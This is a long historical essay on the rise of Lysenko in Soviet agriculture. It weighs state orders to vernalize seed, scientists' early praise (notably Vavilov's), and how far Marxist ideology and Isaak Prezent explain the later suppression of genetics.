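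Elina is right that the demand reached well beyond Ukraine. By 1931 the agriculture ministry of the whole Soviet Union had taken up vernalization and founded a journal to popularize it. From then on the ministry was both ordering farms to use the method and paying for its publicity, which left little room to question it. But "doomed" is too strong for 1929, when the authorities had a published plan for testing from people they employed. Following that plan would have taken only time. The Ukrainian ministry's early support probably helps explain why they chose this method over the others for national use.

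### What the harvests can tell us

Borinskaya and her co-authors report that by 1935 the practice had proved unrealistically laborious, and that it could do harm because treated seed germinated less well. A farm can fill the resulting gaps in the field by sowing more seed, but that uses up grain it could have eaten or delivered to the state. Harvest per hectare doesn't account for the extra seed or the hours of work.

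Officials investigated Lysenko's methods only after Khrushchev's fall in 1964, when the ministry of agriculture and two academies formed a joint commission to examine Lysenko's experimental farm at Lenin Hills, outside Moscow. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the commission concluded that Lysenko had carried out and tested his experiments improperly and that all his farming techniques were either ineffective or harmful. The commission could write this because Lysenko had lost his protector, and its members may have held grudges against him. But its conclusion about vernalization agrees with what farms had found thirty years earlier.

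The damage from some of Lysenko's later schemes is easier to see. He denied that plants of the same species compete, so he recommended planting young trees close together in clusters. The government used this method in the huge tree-planting programme begun in 1948, and the losses were extensive. Young, summarizing Lewontin and Levins, reports an estimate that cluster planting wasted one billion roubles. Lysenko also wrote a scientific memorandum in favour of Khrushchev's Virgin Lands campaign of 1954, whose disastrous results were among the main charges against Khrushchev ten years later. Lysenko shares the blame as an adviser, but Khrushchev proposed the campaign.

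Lewontin and Levins compiled statistics on Soviet yields of wheat, the most important crop, and found no sign that Lysenkoism had reduced them. This contradicts the common belief that Lysenko ruined Soviet harvests, but they also wrote that the movement produced no breakthrough in farm productivity.

National yields are good evidence against a catastrophe. If Lysenko's methods had been widely used and had halved the harvest on the farms that used them, the average would have fallen sharply. A smaller loss would be almost impossible to detect. If vernalization cut yields by a tenth on a tenth of the wheat land, the national average would fall by 1 per cent, or 8 kilograms per hectare from a normal yield of 800. Borinskaya and her co-authors put ordinary wheat yields at the time of the 1948 session at 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, and at up to 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. A slightly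 dry spring would hide a loss of 8 kilograms.

The averages also combine Lysenko's influence with the effects of collectivization, war, recovery and other changes on Soviet farms. They include the work of breeders who did not follow his methods. Luk'ianenko, the wheat breeder who publicly praised Michurinist biology in 1948, developed high-yielding varieties while Lysenko was in power. Gains from such varieties could offset losses from Lysenko's techniques and leave the national average unchanged. The statistics also cannot show how much more grain Soviet farms would have grown if geneticists had kept their laboratories and students.

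Soviet officials faced the same difficulty in the 1930s. If vernalization did no good, or did moderate harm, a commissar could not have seen this in the harvest totals, and the reports from farms suggested that it helped. Only side-by-side trials of the kind that the four experts recommended in 1929 could have shown him clearly whether it worked.

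## What plant scientists did to help Lysenko rise

Officials ordered farms to vernalize seed and ignored their experts' request for tests, but those experts had called the technique promising. Other plant scientists went further and praised Lysenko by name. Roll-Hansen has argued since the 1980s that this support was one of the main causes of Lysenkoism, and that the scientists who gave it meant well.

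### Roll-Hansen's argument

In *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, a report on his research year in Berlin in 1987–88, Roll-Hansen accepted Joravsky's picture of terror and bossism but thought it left out half of the story. Political intervention in genetics began around 1936. By then, he wrote, Lysenko had already won wide support among scientists, and the people who debated science policy had come to accept a view of science that made strong political intervention legitimate. Roll-Hansen wanted historians to study what he called the "complicity of science in its own destruction".

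He developed this into the argument of *The Lysenko Effect* (2005). Lysenko's early findings about how plants develop were modest but real, and they earned him the respect of competent scientists. The government was opening research institutes faster than it could train people to staff them, so many of his colleagues could not tell a sound claim from a weak one. Soviet scientists had also learned to judge a theory by its usefulness, and those who badly wanted a theory to be useful accepted it before they had good evidence that it was. The publisher's description of the book, which Bhandari (2004) copied to a mailing list, calls this a "wishful-thinking syndrome" and blames it on ideological and economic pressure to produce visible benefits for society.

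This account doesn't require anyone to have been a fraud or a coward, which makes it a real alternative to the top-down explanation, in which scientists either resisted the party or gave in to it. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence, because Lysenko could have been a respectable physiologist even if wishful thinking among scientists contributed little to his rise.

### Lysenko's reputation as a physiologist

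A visitor who met Lysenko in Azerbaijan in the 1920s found him a fearless and talented experimenter, but uneducated and so conceited that he thought himself a new messiah of biology. Turney, who quotes the visitor, agrees with Roll-Hansen that the vernalization experiments fitted what plant physiologists already knew. Researchers in several countries were then studying how temperature and light control flowering, and expected the research to be very useful in practice.

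Even some of Lysenko's later complaints about genetics were less eccentric than they now sound. Turney notes that many biologists, in the Soviet Union and elsewhere, were uncomfortable with the idea of a gene that never changes, because it seemed to leave natural selection with nothing to act on. Geneticists were answering this objection in the early 1930s by showing how selection could act on small inherited differences, but a biologist who had not followed that work could still find Lysenko's objection reasonable.

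The best evidence against Lysenko's early reputation comes from Sydney Harland, a British cotton geneticist who met him in 1933. Frankel's *Science and Politics*, a 1949 article for New Zealand readers, quotes Harland as having found Lysenko "completely ignorant of the elementary principles of genetics and plant physiology". Harland said that talking to him was like explaining calculus to a man who did not know his twelve-times table. If competent visitors saw this at once, Soviet scientists had little excuse for taking Lysenko seriously.

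Harland cannot have made the remark in 1933, as Frankel says, because in it he says that he has worked on genetics and plant breeding for some 35 years, and in 1898 he was seven. He must have made it in the late 1940s, perhaps in December 1948, when, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, he was one of three British geneticists who criticized Lysenko in *The Listener*. By then Lysenko had destroyed Soviet genetics, and Harland had good reason to remember him unfavorably. The remark is good evidence that Lysenko knew little genetics, which nobody disputes, and weaker evidence of how much physiology he knew. Frankel, who had no sympathy for Lysenko, wrote in the same article that people all over the world had tried vernalization and that Lysenko's theory of plant development had caused "a good deal of interest in Russia and abroad".

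Roll-Hansen is therefore probably right about Lysenko's reputation, but it covered only his work on the timing of plant growth and flowering. It gave no support to his claims about harvests, let alone heredity. In 1929, officials in Ukraine did most to extend it to those subjects. The question for Roll-Hansen's thesis is how much scientists helped them.

### Too many institutes, too few scientists

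Soviet agricultural science grew very fast. More than 2,000 people attended a congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929, and Soviet leaders sent telegrams of welcome. In February 1930 Vavilov wrote to Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian geneticist working in the United States, that conditions for research were constantly improving and that the demand for science was "incredible".

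The shortage of trained staff was partly deliberate. In 1928 the government put mining engineers from Shakhty on trial for sabotage, beginning a campaign against specialists who had made their careers under the tsar. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov say that this campaign and the shortage together sped up Lysenko's promotion. Roll-Hansen stresses that Vavilov was also responsible, because he was the main organizer of the system that no longer required the usual qualifications.

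Foreign visitors saw no sign of low standards at Vavilov's own institute. Harland went to the Soviet Union in 1933, the British geneticist Cyril Darlington in 1934 and Frankel in 1935. When they later compared notes, they agreed that the institute's practical plant breeding was sound and that hardly any other country did as much of it. But they had seen the best institute in the country, so their agreement tells us little about a new experimental station in the provinces.

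A more awkward problem for Roll-Hansen is that the scientists whose approval counted most in the early years had excellent training. Vavilov had worked in England with William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, and the four experts of 1929 were experienced specialists. Poor training may explain why Lysenko later found many followers among junior agronomists, but it cannot explain why the leaders of the field spoke well of him.

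### Judging a theory by its results

Soviet science policy rested on two principles that *Wishful Science* (Roll-Hansen 2008) treats as central to the Lysenko affair. The unity of theory and practice meant that research should serve production, and the practice criterion of truth made practical success the test of whether a theory was correct.

The practice criterion alone did not favour Lysenko. An agronomist who took it literally would have run proper trials of vernalization and dropped it if it failed. Roll-Hansen (2013), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, describes two additions that changed the criterion's effect. Success meant short-run economic and social success, and political authorities decided whether a theory had achieved it. A scientist who doubted Lysenko was then contradicting an official finding of success, and could not simply reply that more careful tests might overturn it.

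Joravsky had noticed earlier how this protected Lysenko once party leaders had approved his methods. Roll-Hansen adds that scientists shared the same way of thinking, which had already weakened their defences. Geneticists did defend their subject mainly by its usefulness, as we would expect if he is right. At the 1939 debate they pointed to the practical achievements of genetics. At the 1948 session the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii reminded his audience that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists, and the botanist Petr Zhukovskii promised to accept Lysenko's method if it worked in practice.

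This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a geneticist who thought the criterion was nonsense would have made the same speech. The audience was party philosophers in 1939 and farm officials and agronomists in 1948, and usefulness was the argument most likely to persuade them. The geneticists' promise in the early 1930s to produce new varieties in four to five years is a better example of wishful thinking, since they would soon have to deliver. But they may have made even that promise to keep their funding.

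Like Lewontin and Levins, Roll-Hansen had a reason beyond the documents to prefer one cause to another, though this does not make him wrong. His reason was philosophical. He wrote that his ideas about the practice criterion had become clearer in Berlin, where he argued sharply with colleagues over whether scientists discover facts or construct them socially. He thought they discover them, and according to the publisher, *The Lysenko Effect* draws parallels between Lysenko's science and Western theories of social construction. Bhandari traces the argument to Dominique Lecourt, a French philosopher who had criticized early Bolshevik thinkers for treating science as an instrument. Turney, who admired the book, suggested that planning science turns into policing what scientists think only under rather special conditions, and in the Soviet case those conditions included a dictatorship.

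### Vavilov's praise

In August 1932 Vavilov spoke at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York, before many of the world's leading geneticists. He spoke first in a session on evolution, followed by R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, the founders of its mathematical theory. Most of his paper was about his expeditions and the wild relatives of crops, but he also drew attention to Lysenko's "remarkable discovery" of simple physiological methods for shortening a plant's growth period and turning winter varieties into spring ones (Crow 1992, *Sixty Years Ago*).

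Vavilov called the methods physiological and did not mention higher yields in the passage that Crow quotes. A geneticist listening in Ithaca would have understood that the treatment changed how a winter plant grew that year. But the phrase about turning winter varieties into spring ones was imprecise, and Lysenko later claimed to do this permanently, by changing the plants' heredity. After the congress, maize geneticists circulated a description of the method from Lysenko's own journal, warning that its importance depended on whether the claims held up.

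The second piece of evidence is *Theoretical Bases of Plant Breeding*, a large treatise that Vavilov edited in 1935 to sum up the work of his school. Roll-Hansen points out that Lysenko's methods and ideas had a prominent place in it. Vavilov's own chapters, described in *Vavilov and his institute*, rest on a very different idea of breeding. One sets out his law of homologous series, according to which related species vary in parallel, so a botanist who knows all the forms of wheat can predict which forms of rye will be found. Another explains where in the world to look for new forms. In Vavilov's view, a breeder improved a crop by finding and combining inherited differences that already existed. By 1935 Lysenko was saying that a breeder could create the differences by changing the plant's conditions. A reader of the treatise could reasonably conclude that Vavilov thought the two approaches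 compatible.

In the summer of 1935, Vavilov was still vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates, which is the hardest part of the record to excuse. According to Roll-Hansen, Vavilov praised Lysenko's physiology and disagreed from the start with his ideas on genetics and breeding, but was reluctant to criticize them in public. He hoped that proper experiments would eventually convince even the political leaders. Whether this excuses his conduct in 1935 depends on when Lysenko turned against genetics. Roll-Hansen dates Lysenko's campaign for his own theory of heredity to the middle of the decade, which would make Vavilov a few months slow to react. Soyfer says Lysenko was already proclaiming by 1934 that genetics was hostile to communism. If Soyfer is right, Vavilov was defending a man who had already attacked his discipline on political grounds.

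### How free Vavilov was

After the famine of 1932–33, Iakovlev asked Vavilov to help Lysenko, and a request from a commissar was close to an order. Vavilov was president of the Lenin Academy, which served Iakovlev's farms, and he directed two institutes that depended on government money. He might have said anything he said in support of Lysenko after that request out of obedience.

The speech in Ithaca came earlier, in August 1932, so the request cannot explain it. Vavilov represented Soviet agricultural science abroad, and vernalization had been government policy for over a year. But he also had his own reason to be enthusiastic. By 1940 his institute's collection held over 36,000 samples of wheat, according to *Vavilov and his institute*, and they came from climates as different as Ethiopia and Siberia. Vernalization made the collection more useful to breeders by bringing some of these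 plants into flower together, so Vavilov would have wanted it even without official support for Lysenko.

Vavilov's later conduct also suggests that he did not praise Lysenko in 1932 only out of fear. He openly criticized Lysenko's theories in December 1936, when the political police were already arresting scientists, and again in October 1939. If fear alone explained his praise, he should have praised Lysenko even more in 1939. He more likely believed in Lysenko's physiology, disliked his genetics, and spoke out when Lysenko's attack on genetics left him no middle position.

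Not everything Vavilov said was sincere. The International Congress of Genetics met in Edinburgh in 1939, after the Soviet authorities had failed to hold it in Moscow, and the organizers named him president. Shortly before it opened, he wrote that Soviet geneticists did not think it possible to take part, and the congress lost 50 papers. Crow writes that nobody who knew Vavilov believed the letter expressed his real feelings. Some months later, he argued against Lysenko before the party's philosophers. According to his text in *Genetics in the Soviet Union*, he began by saying that all developments in Soviet genetics dated from the establishment of the Soviet regime. He may have meant it, because the regime had paid for nearly everything he built, but a man in his position also had to say it.

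Borinskaya and her co-authors write that Vavilov did what Iakovlev asked "in good faith". That fits the evidence for the years up to about 1934. In the summer of 1935, Vavilov's beliefs and his orders both favored supporting Lysenko, so his public speeches cannot show which one motivated him. By then Lysenko had official support that he did not owe to Vavilov, but he had little formal training and needed the standing among scientists that Vavilov could give him.

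### The Demchinskys and the tsar's experts

Olga Elina's comparison of Lysenko with the Demchinskys helps test how much such standing mattered. The Demchinskys, a father and son, wanted Russian farmers to grow cereals in beds, much as gardeners grow vegetables, but their method failed to win acceptance before the Revolution. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov present Elina's chapter as showing the scientific community's role in promoting Lysenko's career. On this reading, Soviet scientists did not block Lysenko's miracle cure as their predecessors under the tsar had blocked the Demchinskys'.

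However, the two cases differed in more than the scientists involved. Under the tsar, millions of peasant households and private landowners decided for themselves what to sow. Even if every professor in Russia had endorsed the Demchinskys, the ministry could only have recommended their method. By 1931 the Soviet government could send an order to the collective farms and receive reports that they had carried it out. Growing wheat in beds and vernalization both took a great deal of work, but vernalization rested on a real effect that interested physiologists for its own sake.

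Separating the scientists' influence from the state's requires Soviet cases in which scientists objected and officials went ahead anyway. Lysenko's career includes several. In 1929 the experts wanted tests first, but officials did not wait for the results. In 1936 the leading geneticists and several senior breeders rejected his theories, and two years later he was president of the Lenin Academy. After the 1948 ban, party ideologists looked for figures like Lysenko in other sciences. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how meetings in 1950 celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells form out of shapeless living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed to have turned viruses into bacteria. Neither claim had grown out of respectable research, as Lysenko's had.

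By 1950 official support was enough to make a false theory triumph in Soviet biology, but it is less certain that it was already enough in 1929. Officials still asked experts for advice then, even if they followed only the part they liked, and a flat rejection from Vavilov, Maksimov and the others would have been more embarrassing to ignore than a request for trials. Elina, however, concludes that the Soviet Russia of the early 1930s was doomed to adopt vernalization, which suggests she did not think a rejection would have stopped it. In the Demchinsky case, sceptical scientists helped to stop a miracle cure, but the state then had no means of imposing one, so the case doesn't show whether scientists could have stopped Iakovlev.

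### The scientists who opposed him

Borinskaya and her co-authors object to the idea that science was complicit. They write that most geneticists and agronomists opposed Lysenko and that many of them were shot between 1936 and 1938, though nobody has exact numbers for either group. His critics at the December 1936 session included Nikolai Kol'tsov and Aleksandr Serebrovskii, two of the founders of Soviet genetics, and the breeder Petr Konstantinov. Another was Petr Lisitsyn, one of the four experts who had called vernalization promising in 1929.

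Lisitsyn's change of sides helps to reconcile the two accounts. Roll-Hansen's narrative runs from 1927 to 1937, and the support he describes came mostly before 1935, when Lysenko was known for chilling seed. The opposition that Borinskaya and her co-authors describe became open once Lysenko attacked genetics, so the same man could first support him and later oppose him. Roll-Hansen's claim of "wide" support still looks too strong, even for the early period. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov mention only "several" plant scientists who helped popularize Lysenko's ideas, and the help usually had limits. Vavilov wanted a tool for breeders, and the four experts wanted trials.

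Soyfer objects on different grounds, arguing that the party's leaders wholeheartedly embraced Lysenko's promises and that political dictatorship did the damage. The two historians disagree less about the events than about where the explanation should start. Soyfer starts with the people who had the power to ban genetics, while Roll-Hansen asks why the scientists they were paying gave them such poor advice. Roll-Hansen writes that by 1948 independent judgement on politically sensitive questions had seriously eroded and debate had become a ritual. But terror could have eroded that judgement just as well as a mistaken philosophy, and since both were at work from 1936, historians cannot tell from scientists' later silence which one did more.

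### Lysenko's new defenders

The argument that scientists share responsibility has also been made in Russia by an admirer of Lysenko, Lev Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the Institute of General Genetics in Moscow. In *Unknown Lysenko* (2014), he called Lysenko a founder of plant developmental biology and a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that don't alter the genes themselves. He also wrote of the 1948 session that "the geneticists themselves contributed to what happened". Among his reasons were that geneticists of the 1920s had treated genes as all-powerful and the environment as little more than a source of food, and that they had persecuted supporters of Lamarck. He gave the example of Paul Kammerer, an Austrian biologist who killed himself after Bateson had accused him of faking evidence.

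Borinskaya works at the same institute, which is named after Vavilov. She and her co-authors reply that Zhivotovsky ignores facts, distorts quotations and leaves out the details of the Kammerer case. They also point out that Muller had shown in 1926 that X-rays change genes, so geneticists knew that the environment could affect heredity. That is a good reply to the charge that geneticists thought nothing outside the organism could change a gene, but it does not quite address whether a plant can change in a useful direction and pass the change on. Frankel had given the geneticists' answer to that question in 1949, when he wrote that genes do change but nobody had found evidence that they change in the direction the organism needs.

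Epigenetics does not support Lysenko's claim about wheat either. Plant biologists have since found that chilling a plant switches certain genes on or off, and that this change lasts after the cold ends. But the plant resets these genes when it makes seed, so its offspring do not inherit the effect.

Other defenders have gone further than Zhivotovsky. Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower and former student of Lysenko, also published a book in 2014, with money from a state programme of the Ministry of Culture. He presented Lysenko as a patriot with an Orthodox Christian outlook who had saved the country from famine, and called geneticists national traitors. The entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin accepts that the 1948 session was a pogrom that destroyed science, but he blames Central Committee ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department, and clears both Stalin and Lysenko.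 MIT Technology Review's *When Biology Meets Ideology* (2016) quotes Loren Graham on a Russian book called *General Biology*, which attacks natural selection as a source of materialism and praises the inheritance of acquired characters. Graham saw the book as part of a wider revival. The revival reverses Lysenko's politics, since he had attacked genetics for not being materialist enough and called his own doctrine creative Darwinism.

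Many geneticists and historians in Russia criticized these books, and the quarrel spread to newspapers and television. Borinskaya and her co-authors connect it with nostalgia for Stalin, anti-Western politics and a campaign to discredit Vavilov that arose while officials were trying to take the main building and experimental farms of his plant institute. More scholarly work has also continued. In 2024 M. V. Vinarsky published a 304-page study of Lysenko's "new doctrine of species", his late theory that one species can abruptly turn into another. Shleeva (2025) reviewed the study in a Russian journal.

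### Causing and deserving blame

Zhivotovsky and Roll-Hansen both say that scientists contributed to the disaster, but they mean different scientists in different years. Roll-Hansen is writing about those who helped Lysenko before 1936, and he calls the 1948 ban an illegitimate political intervention. Zhivotovsky is writing about the geneticists whom Lysenko defeated in 1948, and he treats their views as part of the reason he won. Vavilov's kindness to Lysenko in 1932 does not support Zhivotovsky's claim, and by 1948 Vavilov had been dead for five years.

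Saying that Vavilov "contributed" to Lysenko's rise leaves open whether he was to blame. He may well have been a cause, in the sense that Lysenko would have risen more slowly without him, but blame depends on what he could have known and what else he could have done. Vavilov had done nothing wrong, because in 1932 he reported a real effect that breeders could use, and nobody could have guessed that Lysenko, who discovered it, would shut down genetics. Roll-Hansen's word "complicity" blurs the distinction between cause and blame, because we normally use it for people who knew what they were joining.

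By the summer of 1935, Vavilov knew that vernalization had given disappointing results on farms and that Lysenko was blaming enemies for them. He could have kept silent, but he defended Lysenko. He deserves some blame for that, though less than the officials who had skipped the tests and had far more power to stop the campaign.

Vavilov also failed to insist on proper trials before farms treated another million hectares, though as president of the Lenin Academy until 1935 he was better placed to do so than any other scientist in the country. Roll-Hansen says that Vavilov expected experiments to settle the matter eventually. He was right about what they would show, but he waited for the political leaders to be persuaded, and the arrests began in 1936.

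## How much Marxist ideology explains

The officials who ordered vernalization (chilling wheat) and the scientists who praised it did not need Marxism to take an interest in it. The rejection of genetics was harder to explain, and during the Cold War many Western writers attributed it to Marxism.

### The Cold War argument

Conway Zirkle, a botanist at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of these writers. His *Death of a Science in Russia* gave English readers the main speeches of the 1948 session. The Spectator (1950) remarked that outsiders had until then discussed the session with incomplete information. He followed it with *Evolution, Marxian Biology, and the Social Scene* (1959).

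The strong form of the argument is that a state that enforced Marxism had to reject genetics. Marxists believe that social conditions make people what they are, and they expected socialism to produce better people. If acquired characteristics are inherited, each generation passes its improvement on to the next, but geneticists taught that good living conditions do not change genes in a useful direction.

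Journalists shortened this argument further. In 1948, Time's *Dear Teacher* said that Soviet science had to take the "Communist view that Environment Is All". The argument persisted after the Cold War. Beauchamp (2001) writes that Lysenko's side rejected genes a priori and that genetics was "anathema to Marxists", who wanted to believe that people have a history and not a nature.

Communists proudly made much the same claim. The Left Berlin's *Reductionism and Epigenetics* quotes Lysenko's 1948 statement that a materialist theory of evolution was "unthinkable" without the inheritance of acquired characters. In *The Achievements of Marxism-Leninism in the Field of Genetics*, Lumer, an American party member with a doctorate in biology, presented the dispute as a struggle between bourgeois and socialist science. Stalin, who was himself sympathetic to Lamarck, had struck that contrast out of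 Lysenko's 1948 address.

Lysenko and his opponent Zirkle both held that Marxism implied Lysenko's biology, but their agreement is weak evidence because both gained from the claim. It let Lysenko treat any critic as an enemy of Marxism, and it let Zirkle hold Marxism responsible for what Lysenko had done. Kojevnikov (1998) observes that critics of the Stalinist system made the Lysenko case the main example of Soviet ideology applied to science. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, thinks the outcome was less typical of relations between science and ideology than people often think.

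The argument that Marxist ideology explains Lysenko's victory needs historical evidence, such as evidence that Marx and Engels committed their followers to the inheritance of acquired characters, that Soviet plans for human beings depended on it, or that Marxist philosophy left no room for genes.

### What Marx and Engels wrote about heredity

Engels's unfinished essay "The Role of Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man" is the one good text supporting Zirkle's side. It describes early humans passing on the dexterity their hands had gained through work. According to Joravsky, Soviet Marxist biologists of the 1920s all took it for granted that Engels had endorsed the inheritance of acquired characters. The Lamarckists among them applauded him and the geneticists gently corrected him, so a Soviet Marxist at the time could say that Engels was wrong about heredity and remain a Marxist. Engels's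 view was also not unusual in the 1870s, when Darwin shared it.

Beyond this essay, the Marxist classics offer little to explain Lysenkoism. Marx and Engels published only one extensive comment on natural science, Engels's *Anti-Dühring*, and discussed technical biology only occasionally, in letters and notebooks. Georgii Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, held that Marxism begins where Darwinism leaves off, so a Marxist need not take sides on biological questions. Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist after Engels's death, leaned towards Lamarck, but wrote that historical materialism did not oblige anyone to choose Lamarck over Darwin and that biologists had to settle the question by research. Plekhanov and Kautsky both praised Hugo de Vries, a pioneer of genetics, because his theory that new forms arise by sudden mutation made revolutions look natural.

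The official reading of Engels was still neutral between Lamarckism and genetics when Lysenko was becoming famous. In 1933 the Timiriazev Institute, which existed to develop a Marxist natural science, published a short anthology called *Marx, Engels, Lenin on Biology*. Its editors criticized both Lamarckists and geneticists for bringing Engels into their dispute. They said his essay on the transition from ape to man had neither posed nor solved the problem of how traits are inherited.

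### Better plants and better people

Some people did hope to improve humanity by improving living conditions. Paul Kammerer, the Austrian Lamarckist, had promised that a better life would change people and then their children. As MIT Technology Review explains, a Marxist could therefore expect a brighter and healthier "Soviet man." Young agrees with Joravsky that Lysenko did not derive his doctrine from Lamarckian ideas, but thinks such ideas attracted people who wanted to create a new humanity.

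Rispoli (2014), in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism*, quotes Loren Graham's judgement that Lysenko "never claimed that his views on heredity were applicable to human beings". Lysenko attacked every attempt to alter human heredity as a bourgeois influence on science. In his 1947 letter to Stalin, he said that capitalist countries had developed genetics for eugenics and racism, not for farming.

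He was following the official line. In the 1920s the Academy of Sciences, with Lenin's active support, had set up a commission on natural resources that included a Bureau of Eugenics. The bureau later dropped eugenics and became the Institute of Genetics, which Lysenko took over in 1940. Between 1929 and 1931 Stalin's ideologists put an end to work on eugenics. They declared that biology had no bearing on social theory or policy and that only fascists and racists thought otherwise. This ruled out any biological scheme for improving people, whether Lamarckian or genetic.

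Marxists also had little need for Lamarckian inheritance to argue that people could be improved. If schools and factories could make better people within one generation, they could do it again in the next, without the improvements being inherited. The inheritance of acquired characters would even have been an embarrassment, because it implied that the children of serfs and labourers were born with the damage from centuries of bad conditions.

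Ideology did hurt genetics, but in a different way from the one Zirkle's argument requires. Soviet geneticists had been involved in eugenics, and after 1933 the Nazis claimed support from the science of heredity. Opponents could use both facts against the geneticists without any theory of how wheat responds to cold.

### Geneticists who argued as Marxists

Dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy of nature, held that everything is material and develops through internal conflict and sudden change. Neither Graham nor Joravsky found that it led to Lysenko's biology. Their best evidence is what Soviet Marxists said before Lysenko had any power over them.

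Between fifty and a hundred biologists joined Marxist discussion groups in the 1920s, and at first most leaned towards Lamarckism. By the end of the decade most had accepted genetics, as biologists abroad were also doing, and the followers of Abram Deborin, who then dominated Soviet philosophy, were willing to approve Morgan's theory as Marxism realized in biology. Sheehan (1978) likewise finds that the Soviet debate resembled the debate elsewhere, apart from its references to dialectical materialism. The biologist Boris Zavadovskii told a congress in London in 1931 that science had outgrown Lamarck's simple explanation of heredity and that the true one lay in the more complex formulae of Mendel and Morgan, though he also criticized geneticists who ignored the environment altogether.

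Zavadovskii was still arguing as a Marxist at the 1948 session. He had a copy of *Anti-Dühring* at hand and quoted Marx and Engels at length. He had prepared a diagram that placed true Darwinism between two errors, just as the party line ran between a right and a left deviation. He cast Lysenko as the renegade.

Stalin imposed his own version of Marxism in 1930, and for several years it favoured neither side. The strong claim therefore faces a problem even if its defenders discount the 1920s because Stalin had not yet imposed his version. At a meeting of the Timiriazev Institute in March 1931, speakers called for a single Marxist-Leninist school of biology and condemned both Lamarckism and Morganism, but none could say what the new biology would contain. Members of the institute went on developing their own theories under Marxist labels. Mikhail Navashin, a geneticist, studied how the age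 of seeds affects their mutation rate, and Nikolai Krenke described the ageing of plants in terms of the unity of opposites. The authorities dissolved the institute in 1936, and Lysenko's followers discarded nearly all its work.

The 1931 meeting does show one way ideology mattered. Stalin's philosophers had demanded a biology unlike anything bourgeois professors taught. The professional Marxist biologists could not supply one, but Lysenko could, because his biology was clearly unlike Morgan's. This demand, like the demand for quick harvests, made room for somebody like him, but neither required him to hold a particular view of heredity.

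Some Marxists did find genetics hard to reconcile with their philosophy. John Maynard Smith, in an interview for Web of Stories, recalled thinking that "classical Mendelian genetics was damned undialectical". Genes were supposed to determine how an embryo develops while development had no effect on genes, and a Marxist expects influence to run both ways. He remained suspicious even after he had become highly critical of the Soviet Union, and his doubts led him to spend a good deal of time on an experiment that bore on whether acquired characters are inherited. Such views may have made some Soviet Marxists readier to listen to Lysenko, but they do not explain why anyone would shut down genetics research.

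Lewontin and Levins go further than Graham and Joravsky in clearing Marxist philosophy of blame. They say that nothing in Marx, Lenin or Mao can contradict particular physical facts, because dialectics offers only warnings, such as that conditions change. Young thought this view of dialectics too modest. Their argument also comes close to settling the question by definition, since a philosophy that cannot conflict with any fact cannot have misled Lysenko about wheat. The historical record of what Soviet Marxists actually concluded is better evidence.

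### What Prezent added

Isaak Prezent argued at different times that Marxism agreed with genetics and that it did not. He had joined the party at nineteen and taught the philosophy of biology in Leningrad. In 1930 he gave a major speech at a national congress of biologists on the harmony between Marxism and Morgan's genetics. By the end of that year the party had condemned Deborin's philosophy, and Prezent was denouncing the views he had just defended. He still opposed Lamarckism. In 1932 he criticized the inheritance of acquired characters as mechanistic, a serious fault in official philosophy, because it treated the organism as passively shaped by its surroundings. Within a few years he was the chief theorist of Lysenko's school, which accepted the inheritance of acquired characters.

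The historian Douglas Weiner, whom Rispoli cites, found that Prezent began his campaign for a proletarian biology by attacking ecology, not genetics.

Sources disagree about when Prezent joined Lysenko. Rispoli says the two men met at the congress of geneticists and breeders in 1929 and again in Odessa in 1934, when, by Prezent's own account, they realized that they needed each other. Kouprianov's *The "Soviet Creative Darwinism" (1930s-1950s)* gives 11 February 1932 as their first documented meeting and dates close cooperation from that summer or autumn. Joravsky says 1933 or 1934. The disagreement is partly over whether to count from their meeting, their work together or their first joint publication, which appeared in 1935. But 1934 is too late for the beginning. In 1933 Prezent, then working for a government commission that assisted scientists, wrote to specialists that nobody had proposed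 Lysenko for its annual prize and asked for their opinions. Vavilov answered that vernalization was the major achievement of recent decades in plant physiology.

Every date except 1929 is later than the 1931 order telling farms to vernalize seed, and nothing suggests that the 1929 meeting led to cooperation. Prezent therefore had no part in Lysenko's first success, and neither did Marxist theory, which reached Lysenko mainly through Prezent.

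Prezent's contribution came in the mid-1930s, when Lysenko turned from farming technique to heredity. At a meeting with farm workers, in front of Stalin, Lysenko admitted that to his shame he had not really studied Darwin, and that Prezent had shown him his work was rooted in Darwin's. *Pravda* printed the speech in January 1936. Prezent also gave him the vocabulary to present claims about wheat as claims about materialism. Historians disagree about which man led the other. Weiner and Medvedev think that Lysenko turned Prezent against genetics, while Krementsov, Vadim Birstein and Rispoli give Prezent the leading part. Joravsky suspects that Prezent saw what Lysenko's work could mean for genetics before Lysenko did, and credits Prezent with an unusual sense of the party chiefs' mood.

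Prezent's Marxism had been compatible with genetics in 1930. His sense of what his superiors wanted explains why he turned against genetics much better than a rereading of Marx does. He may not have been essential, since one or two other ideologists were also showing dissatisfaction with genetics in 1932. Without an ideologist like him, though, Lysenko might have remained a celebrated agronomist who disliked professors.

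### Both sides claim Darwin

Lysenko's followers treated "Lamarckist" as an insult, which would be surprising if Soviet Marxism had required Lamarck's principle. Kouprianov, a historian of science in St Petersburg, sampled articles from Lysenko's journal *Yarovizatsiia* ("Vernalization") for 1935 to 1941 and found about 25 references to Darwin for every one to Lamarck. He also compared the journal with four other Soviet journals of biology and agriculture, and found that *Yarovizatsiia* contained 90 per cent of all the references to Darwin's works in his sample for 1929 to 1941.

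Lysenko's authors were partly citing what was available, since Russian readers could choose among more than forty separate publications of Darwin and only a couple of Lamarck. The comparison also covers only five journals out of several hundred. Kouprianov counted references to Darwin and Lamarck, not to Marx or Engels, so the study measures ideology only indirectly. But a gap of 90 per cent to 10 is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, and the reasons for it can be found in the articles.

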